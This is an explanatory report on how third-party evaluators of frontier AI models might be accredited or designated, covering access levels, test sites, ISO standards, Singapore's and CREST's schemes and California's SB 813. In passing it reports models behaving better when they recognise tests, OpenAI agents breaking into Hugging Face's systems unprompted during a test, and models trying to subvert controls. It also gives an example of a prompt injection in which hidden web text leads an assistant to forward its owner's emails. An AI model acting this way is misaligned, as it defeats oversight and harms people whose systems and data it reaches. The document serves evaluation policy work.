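# Accreditation of third-party facilities for testing frontier AI models, and access for small developers

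## External testing of frontier models and where it takes place

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or weapons-related biology, and for unsafe behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for. They also let some outside organisations, called evaluators, run tests independently. Evaluators include the research organisations METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, the security company Irregular, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen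 organisations worldwide.

As governments and customers come to rely on evaluators' findings, someone has to confirm that the evaluators are competent. In older fields, such as the testing of electrical goods, an authoritative body accredits a laboratory by examining it and confirming that it is competent to do particular tests. Frontier AI testing has developed largely without accreditation. External testing is so far voluntary and takes place under private agreements. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to submit to it and that the EU's AI Act only recommends it, although governments have begun to decide which evaluators they will recognise.

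### A capability test and a safeguard check

A capture-the-flag exercise is a simple capability test in which the evaluator hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target computer system and asks the model to find it. A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator first connects it to scaffolding, software that supplies tools, a prompting procedure and help with errors. The model then probes the target, and a script records a success if the model returns the flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes extensive use of this format, whose advantages are that scoring is automatic and tasks can range from easy puzzles to long attacks with many steps.

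The institute compares a model's scores with those of humans or earlier models, because a score means little on its own. It also tunes its scaffolding on different tasks from the ones it scores, since using the same tasks would inflate the results. Underestimating a model is harder to rule out, because when a model fails, it may lack the skill or the evaluator may have prompted it badly. Success may also show only that the model is good at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists this possibility among the things a reviewer of such tests should look into.

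A safeguard check assumes that the model can give dangerous help and tests the developer's claim that its protections stop members of the public from getting it. Those protections usually include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, which are separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. The evaluator tries rewordings, disguises and known tricks until the model complies or time runs out, then passes the successful attacks to the developer to fix. In a desk version of the check, the evaluator reads the developer's written safety argument and looks for gaps. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the desk version is weaker because documents describe how safeguards should work, not how they hold up under attack.

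Testing a model's capabilities and testing its safeguards require different versions of the model. Capability evaluators need the safeguards removed, because a refusal can look like an inability, while safeguard evaluators need the same safeguards the public release will have. Evaluators depend on the developer for access to both versions, and even a competent evaluator cannot make up for a missing one.

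In 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe. The evaluators NPR interviewed in 2026 were not much more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said it was very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. Several of the evaluators worried that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave better as a result. An accrediting body could confirm that a laboratory runs a test properly, but this would not show how well the test predicts a model's behaviour in real use.

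### Access levels

An access level describes how much of a model an evaluator can see. Access is usually divided into three levels, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what evaluators can do at each.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This is enough to find many dangerous capabilities and ways around the safeguards, and the chain of thought can show whether a model refused a task or tried and failed. But black-box testing can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

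Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some access to the model's internals. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, and can use them to estimate the chance of a rare answer instead of waiting for it to appear. The evaluator may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), which can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

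White-box access lets an evaluator examine the whole model, including its weights (the learned numbers that make it up), its internal activity as it runs, and information showing how changing each weight would change the output. Full white-box access also includes the developer's documentation. The evaluator can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the model's internal state and observe the effects. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used such methods to find dangerous capabilities that question-and-answer testing had missed.

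Deeper access also exposes more information about the model. Log-probabilities alone can reveal a model's size, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. But evaluators can do white-box testing without receiving a copy of the weights, either through a controlled interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's premises.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to a model, information about it (training data, internal test results, details of safeguards), and time for testing. They propose three combined levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and match them to the wording of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks signatories for "appropriate" access without defining it. Separating access, information and time is useful because developers often provide a lot of one and little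 of another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, plus a wide range of unpublished facts about how they used and monitored AI. Under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, this model access is still black-box, but the information goes well past the minimum.

Time tends to be the scarcest of the three. The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. In 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risk, agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but got four, after it had already narrowed its assessment, according to NPR. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that its lightest, automated round of tests took one to two weeks from start to finished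 report, and that its deepest round took several weeks for testing alone. No evaluator, however competent, could complete the deepest kind of test in the time SecureBio had.

### Where a test runs

A testing site is the premises, computers and networks on which an evaluation runs, whoever owns them. There are four main kinds, and one evaluator may use several.

The most familiar setting for external testing is the developer's remote interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it prompts over a network from its own machines. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's support for independent tests of early, unreleased versions back to GPT-4. The testers of its o3 model included the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), according to the company's answers in the Future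 of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). In a remote test, the model runs in one place and the tools and targets may run in another, so an accreditor who inspected only the evaluator's office would miss part of the test.

Working on the developer's premises removes some of that distance. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they spent six days on site, two at first and four on later invitations. They did not have time to read all the material, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's.

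An evaluator can also test at its own site. Running the model there is straightforward if the developer has published the weights, but otherwise it is much harder to agree on, because the evaluator would have to protect one of the developer's most valuable secrets. More often, the evaluator works from its own site but accesses the model remotely. Even this arrangement can raise questions about the premises. METR, for example, said in one report that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies.

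The last option is a government's classified facility, which suits tests whose contents are secret. Checking whether a model could help build a weapon may require questions, answers and intelligence that no developer holds, and the Frontier Model Forum says outside testers are especially useful in classified areas. Of the five evaluators named above, the UK institute and CAISI are best placed to use such a facility because they are part of government. However, outsiders can check very little of what happens there.

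### Four words for approval

People use the terms accreditation, certification, designation and registration loosely, but they mean different things, as bicycle helmet testing shows. A laboratory drops helmets onto an anvil to see whether they protect the head. An authoritative body accredits the laboratory by examining it and confirming that it does this competently. Accreditation has a scope, so it may cover impact tests but not tests of the strap. A certifying organisation, usually itself accredited, certifies a particular helmet by stating that it meets the safety standard. If the law requires an independent check before sale, the government may designate the laboratories whose checks count. Registration means that the laboratory appears in a public register of companies, which need not involve any test of competence.

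Evaluators now rely mostly on self-disclosure, which fits none of the four. Several have adopted AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions from an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum. Under it, they answer questions about their access, time and conflicts of interest. These disclosures are useful, since they revealed SecureBio's four days, but nobody with authority has confirmed them. In practice, the developer who gives an evaluator access decides whether it is fit to test a frontier model.

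### The pledges of September 2026 and the contracts that followed

In September 2026 the leading developers promised to give evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in an essay of 12 September that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Embedded evaluators work inside a company over a long period, and Amodei wanted them to check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether models behave as intended. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same access.

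Six days later, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead its embedded evaluation work. Faculty would have access "comparable to an employee's", including watching models in training and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It was also talking to METR about taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence, one of which was that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, since it already helps promote Anthropic's products to companies.

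On 22 September, OpenAI published its own proposals for outside assessors, comprising four areas and seven principles. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. A week later, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump. They undertook to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and its pledge on outside evaluators is much looser than Amodei's, since a company could honour it while giving evaluators far less than employee-like access.

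OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The most detailed public terms are in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks at OpenAI's offices, using OpenAI's devices, to judge how well the company's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and see their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected evaluations and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only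 models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. Transluce states that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access.

The other three contracts differ widely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training by trial and reward), a narrower task than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, will work on monitoring and debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thought this looked a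 lot like contract work.

Critics focused more on access to staff and internal messages than on access to models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

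On the published terms, the critics have the stronger argument about Altman's promise. The assessors mostly cannot ask OpenAI staff what went wrong last week, as an employee could. OpenAI's other claim, that the contracts support its commitments under the accord, is easier to accept because those commitments are much less demanding. The assessors will also see transcripts, training records and unreleased models that remote evaluators rarely get. But as thezvi points out, nobody has a contract to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

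## How a testing body is accredited

OpenAI picked its own four assessors and agreed terms with each. A helmet maker can also choose a laboratory whose competence an accreditor has already examined. The accreditation procedure described here comes from such older industries. Two voluntary schemes, one in Singapore and one run by the cybersecurity body CREST, now apply something similar to firms that test AI products, but accreditation for testing frontier models is still a proposal.

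### One applicant's path

If a British evaluator with a dozen staff wanted accreditation for its capture-the-flag tests, it would apply to the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which the government has appointed as the national accreditor.

The evaluator first declares its scope by listing its tests, its methods and the places where it works; a general description such as "a laboratory that tests AI" is not enough. For example, UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025) for the accounting firm KPMG covers security testing of IT products and systems under a National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) scheme. One of the permitted locations is "customer premises meeting conditions specified in NCSC scheme requirements". Accreditation can therefore cover work at a site the laboratory does not own, as long as there are written conditions for the site. Frontier evaluators often work at a developer's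 offices or through its servers, but there are no agreed conditions for these arrangements.

In the next stage, the document review, the evaluator sends UKAS its procedures, staff training records, a list of possible conflicts of interest and evidence that its method works. For capture-the-flag tests, UKAS could look for a rule on how long staff must keep improving the scaffolding before they record that a model has failed. UKAS would need a technical expert to judge whether the rule is adequate. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so that expert may well work for a developer or for one of the evaluator's competitors.

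The assessors then visit and interview staff. They usually pick a finished report and trace it back to the raw records of who ran the test, which version of the model they tested, what prompts and tools they used, and what the model produced. Ideally, a colleague could repeat the evaluation from these records alone. This may be impossible with a remotely hosted model, because the developer can change or retire the version that the evaluator used.

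During the visit or on another day, an assessor watches the evaluator's staff carry out a test from the declared scope. If the model is unreleased, the developer has to agree to let the assessor observe. The evaluator could demonstrate its method on a model with published weights instead, but the assessor would learn little about how the evaluator handles a developer's restrictions and deadlines.

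UKAS gives the evaluator a list of failings to correct by a deadline. Someone who took no part in the assessment then decides whether to accredit it for all, part or none of the scope. After accreditation, the evaluator is subject to surveillance. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, allows up to five years between full reassessments and requires a check on part of the scope at least every two years. Those intervals suit laboratories that test concrete, but a frontier evaluator may face several new generations of models and rewrite most of its tests between visits.

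If a later check finds serious problems, UKAS can suspend the accreditation for the whole scope or only for the affected tests, and can withdraw it if the evaluator does not fix the problems. During a suspension, the evaluator must stop presenting the suspended tests as accredited. It must also work out which past reports the problems affect and tell the customers who relied on them, although suspension does not make earlier results wrong.

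Accreditors answer partly to governments and partly to one another. The UK and the EU countries each appoint a single national accreditor, while several compete in the United States. Teams from other accreditors periodically inspect each one against ISO/IEC 17011, and these inspections also allow accreditors to recognise one another's decisions. No higher body oversees the inspections. The inspectors can establish that UKAS, the UK's accreditor, follows a sound procedure, but if none of them has ever assessed a body that tests frontier AI models, they are poorly placed to notice that UKAS has misjudged one.

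In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a dedicated "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The new body would write its own standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. A specialist body could hire people who understand frontier models, but it would have to recruit them from the same small field as the evaluators and developers.

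### Three ISO standards

An accreditor assesses each applicant against a published standard. The main standards come from two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The three below are used in other industries, and each applies to different parts of an evaluator's work.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to have competent staff, suitable premises and equipment, methods that suit their purpose, and records detailed enough to repeat the work. A laboratory may develop its own method, but must validate it by showing evidence that it is fit for its intended use. If an item arrives in the wrong condition and the customer wants it tested anyway, the laboratory must say in its report that the item's condition may have affected the results. This rule would be useful in frontier testing, where a developer might give a capability evaluator a model that still has its safeguards on.

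The standard also requires the laboratory to evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements. Suppose a model finds the flag in 12 of 40 tasks, a success rate of 30%. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks of that kind, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 16% to 44%. The evaluator cannot calculate how many more flags the model would have found with better scaffolding, and that error may well be larger than the sampling error.

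ISO/IEC 17025 requires impartiality but not separation from the customer, so a developer's in-house laboratory could in principle obtain the same accreditation as METR. ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, deals with independence more directly. An inspector examines something, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, and uses professional judgement to decide whether it meets stated requirements. The standard requires the body to train its inspectors and monitor their work. Its 2012 edition also classifies bodies by independence. Type A bodies, the most independent, may not design, supply, use or maintain the items they inspect, and may not belong to a company that does.

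Two of this autumn's embedded evaluators, Faculty and Goodfire, would have trouble qualifying as type A. Faculty's parent company promotes Anthropic's products, and Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs is hard to distinguish from helping to build the model. No rule requires type A status for this work, so neither arrangement is a violation.

ISO/IEC 17065 applies to organisations that certify products. They must have different people evaluate a product and decide whether to certify it. They may not advise the client on the product's design, and they control the use of their mark after granting it. Any tests they rely on must meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025. But a certifier also needs a specification for the product to meet, and no specification defines what makes a frontier model safe. The doubts that the AI Security Institute expressed in 2024 about certifying models still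 apply.

For a frontier evaluator, ISO/IEC 17025 best fits capability tests that produce a score. ISO/IEC 17020 is better for examining a developer's safeguards or written safety argument, and for most of what embedded evaluators do, because the result is a reasoned judgement. An organisation that does both kinds of work could hold both accreditations, with a separate scope for each. ISO/IEC 17065 would matter only if someone wanted to certify models.

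Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 already exists and is easy to mistake for any of these. The standard sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and accreditors have begun to approve the firms that certify compliance with it. UKAS accredited its first, BSI, after a pilot, and the Singapore Accreditation Council opened a similar route in February 2025 (*Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025). A certified developer has shown an auditor how it assigns responsibility and handles risk, but its models may not have been tested.

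### Singapore's accredited testers

The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs Asia's first scheme to accredit AI testers, which began on 14 October 2026. This voluntary scheme is for companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications, such as a bank's customer service chatbot.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets one technical requirement and four about the company. For the technical requirement, assessors use guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models to check the specific testing services that the applicant claims to offer. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the kit describes five main risks, the tests to run for each and how to interpret the results.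 The company must also have a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore, sustainable finances, enough operational capacity, and a declared line of business that matches what it can do. Applicants pay no fee. The accreditation lasts 12 months, much shorter than a normal ISO cycle, so that the standards can keep up with the technology.

The foundation has admitted AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*. All five were among the seven companies that had expressed early interest in May. Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, explained at the time why buyers need help. He told The Straits Times that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards) against a client's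 system, without adapting them to how the client uses it.

The programme warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that a test covers only the agreed risks at the time of testing. The test does not cover later changes to the system, emergent risks, or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' software. The organisation that buys the test remains responsible for accepting the risk. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accreditation "is not intended to suggest that one firm can test everything".

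The programme does not cover frontier model testing. A firm may test a chatbot that runs on a frontier model, but the test covers only the chatbot. The disclaimers exclude emergent risks, which are the main thing frontier evaluators look for. METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators that frontier developers invite are not among the five firms, and the requirement to do business in Singapore would deter some of them even if the scope were wider.

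On the same day, IMDA published a starter kit for testing AI agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only producing text. In it, IMDA tells testers to examine the agent's whole course of action, including the tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. This is closer to what a frontier evaluator examines. If the foundation adds agent testing to its scopes, accredited firms will learn skills that carry over to frontier testing, although a company's booking agent still poses a much smaller problem than an unreleased model that can break into other organisations' systems.

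### CREST's scheme for security testers

CREST is an international nonprofit that has accredited cybersecurity companies for years, particularly for penetration testing, in which a client pays a company to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. In August 2026 it opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI. Like Singapore's programme, it is voluntary, and companies can apply whether or not they belong to CREST, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for both at the same time.

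CREST examines the applicant's technical expertise, the competence of its individual testers, its methods and tools, its quality controls and how it identifies risks specific to AI. It also examines the evidence behind the applicant's conclusions, so it scrutinizes how the applicant reaches its findings as much as the findings themselves (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*).

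The scope covers the whole system around a model, so an accredited tester should be able to examine the model's instructions, the data it retrieves, its memory and tools, and any other systems its outputs affect. A typical weakness would let hidden text on a web page trick an AI assistant into forwarding its owner's emails. The model may be working normally, and the fault lies in what the surrounding software lets it read and do.

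CREST named no accredited companies at the launch, though one member, Sentrium Security, said it intended to apply. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* covers a different scheme, which opened in July and is for companies that use AI in their own penetration tests. Simpson (2026) wrote on CREST's website that over 50 members had started that process by the day it opened. Because both schemes involve CREST and AI, buyers should check which accreditation a company holds. The launch announcement, as Tarre and Compare the Cloud reported it, did not include disclaimers like Singapore's.

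CREST's scheme comes closer to testing frontier models than Singapore's, because its testers may attack products built on those models and use some of the same techniques as safeguard evaluators. But it covers only whether an attacker could abuse a client's system. Neither scheme accredits anyone to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would break into another company unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

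### A standard for evaluations and a scale for audits

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 does apply to frontier testing, but it concerns the conditions of a particular evaluation, such as access and time, whereas an accreditor examines an organisation and its methods, usually before a customer arrives. AEF-1 therefore covers a gap in the ISO standards, which were written for laboratories that can normally obtain the item and keep it for as long as the test takes. An accredited laboratory could still have been given the same four days as SecureBio. It could not have made OpenAI wait, though it would have had to report any departure from its method.

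Short of full accreditation, a third party could verify the answers that evaluators give under AEF-1. Work on accrediting technology published by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes such mixed approaches, in which a third party oversees or checks a self-assessment. For AEF-1 this would take fairly little work, since the third party could confirm most of the answers from contracts and access logs, though the developer would have to agree to show them.

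Brundage and colleagues grade the audit itself. Their proposal, which no law or contract yet requires, covers a developer's security, internal use of AI and decision-making as well as its models. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
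- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's word and can assess risks across the whole organisation. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take progressively less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

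OpenAI's embedded assessments fall between the first two because the assessors get more non-public information than most outside evaluators have had, but none of them is examining the whole company.

An auditor's accreditation does not determine the assurance level of its audits. An accredited auditor may carry out a shallow audit because the client paid for nothing deeper, while an unaccredited one with unusual access may examine a developer in depth. Brundage and colleagues want both assurance levels and accreditation. They recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, and would have auditors disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when moving to or from a developer. Their report has contributors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, an established product testing company, although contributors do not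 necessarily endorse all of it. Organisations that would need accreditation have therefore helped to design it, which makes the requirements more realistic but is also a reason for someone else to approve them.

### Whether methods must settle first

Accreditation normally presupposes a known test, but competent people agree on few tests for frontier models. Critics can reasonably say that accreditation would therefore lend authority to whatever the first applicants do. It might also entrench their practices even as the science advances.

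The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took a version of this view in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). The roadmap covers AI assurance generally, a British market of more than 524 companies, and not only frontier models. The department considered three ways to raise quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap's conclusion that the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations". According to Burges Salmon, another law firm, the government therefore chose to start with individuals and leave the other two options for later. UKAS would eventually accredit firms, but ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, notes that the technical standards needed for this are still few and narrow.

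Work under way elsewhere supports the claim that methods are immature. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare, which suggests that this is hard now. In the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US and the EU, also try to build a common approach. The network's members have been writing about basic questions that a laboratory in an older field would find answered in its procedures manual. The UK AI Security Institute lists a Canadian paper on what information evaluators should share and a French one on what to prioritise when time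 and computing power run short.

AI systems are also hard to test reliably. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a single test establishes little, because the same input can produce different outputs and a system may behave differently after an update. Repeated runs can measure the variation in outputs. For updates, an accreditor can only require that reports name the exact version tested and do not claim to cover others.

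Still, the objection overstates what accreditation requires. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use its own method if it can show that the method is fit for its intended use, so validation depends largely on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator can validate a method for measuring how many of 40 hacking tasks a model solves with given tools and a given budget. Customers and governments mostly want to know whether the model is incapable of a serious cyberattack, but the evaluator cannot yet validate the method for showing this, because nobody has established how well the task results predict it.

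Supporters of early accreditation reply that an accreditor can start with what it already knows how to judge. It can check whether the evaluator's staff have the skills they claim, whether the evaluator discloses its conflicts of interest, whether its records support its reports, and whether it corrects mistakes. These checks matter in a field where, according to Leung, some testers run generic prompts and call it a service. Singapore took roughly this approach. The AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers, followed it with a longer-running testing programme, and used what it learned to design the accreditation.

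The UK roadmap also questioned this kind of check, describing general requirements for firms' practices and skills as premature. About a year later, Singapore and CREST had both written such requirements, which is evidence against the roadmap's position for ordinary AI products but weaker evidence about frontier models. Singapore's scheme could build on IMDA's testing guidelines and CREST's on a mature penetration testing standard, and neither scheme has run long enough to show that accredited firms do better work.

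An accreditor that checked process first would leave the most important things unchecked. Two accredited evaluators could follow their own procedures and reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and only a proficiency test, in which both test the same item, would reveal this. An evaluator could keep excellent records of a test in which the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Thorough documentation could also make a weak attempt to draw out the model's abilities look rigorous. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, and an accreditor that examines only paperwork would encourage this.

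Early accreditation is probably still worth having if its scope is narrow enough to prevent misunderstanding. The imaginary British evaluator's certificate could truthfully state that the evaluator runs a named set of capture-the-flag tests according to its own validated procedure and reports the statistical uncertainty in the scores. It should also state that a low score does not show that a model cannot hack.

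## Designation by governments in the United States and the European Union

No US or EU authority appears to have designated a private organisation to test frontier models so far, and accreditation alone does not give an evaluator a legal role. A California law allows the state to designate organisations to assess AI risks, and Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, but neither scheme is operating yet. The US federal government has planned its own tests under a voluntary arrangement. In the EU, developers choose their evaluators under a voluntary code, although the European Commission can also appoint its own experts. These rules cover organisations and people, and none provides for certifying a site for frontier model testing.

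### California's voluntary designation

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models.

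The legislature weakened the bill shortly before passing it. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a planned state commission on AI safety and the safety standards the state would have written. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes the commission in its summary, but the enacted text on the same page does not contain it.

Under the enacted text, an applicant must submit its qualifications, information showing how it meets the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to check its statements. The agency will write the criteria, but it has to consider at least whether the applicant:

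- assesses the risks of an AI system or model and identifies the metrics and methodologies behind the assessment;
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement;
- is independent of the company it assesses, which may not manage it or control its conclusions.

The first criterion will be the hardest to apply. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The agency will get help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consider existing standards, so it could borrow from ISO/IEC 17025 or auditing standards.

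None of the four criteria concerns premises or computing power. An evaluator with excellent staff and a rented office could satisfy all of them without having anywhere suitable to run a large model. The agency could add a requirement for facilities, since the criteria are only a minimum, and an applicant's list of "technologies" might show what equipment it has. But the law does not require anyone to visit or inspect the applicant's premises.

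Cybersecurity appears only among the grounds for suspension. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of six kinds of failing:

- not following appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence;
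- lapses in cybersecurity.

California could therefore designate an evaluator without asking how it protects an unreleased model, and examine its security only after a lapse. Waiting until then makes sense for an auditor who mostly reads policies, but it is poorly suited to white-box testing at the evaluator's own site, because suspending the evaluator would not recover stolen weights.

It is also unclear how well the law fits frontier evaluators. The four criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", which seems to mean one already in use, but much frontier testing happens before release. An IVO must also be an AI auditor, which the law defines as one that audits the internal controls companies need to comply with state law. SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, may never perform such an audit. But another clause lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with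 state law, so the agency could probably admit specialist testers.

Each IVO will report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methodologies, describes changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and updates its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full information for five years. The law does not require the reports to list the IVO's findings about particular models.

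The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements, criteria and suspension procedures, but it does not have to designate anyone by then. If it takes until then to publish them, the first annual reports will arrive in 2029 at the earliest.

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. A developer might still want an audit for use in court. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case.

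After the August amendments, BSA still objected that a California framework for IVOs was premature. In 2025, the UK government gave a similar reason for not certifying assurance firms. The objection is weaker against a voluntary scheme, because a developer that distrusts the criteria can ignore them. For the same reason, designation will matter only if customers, courts or other governments decide to rely on it.

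### California's compulsory register

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, creates a public register of AI auditors. The agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

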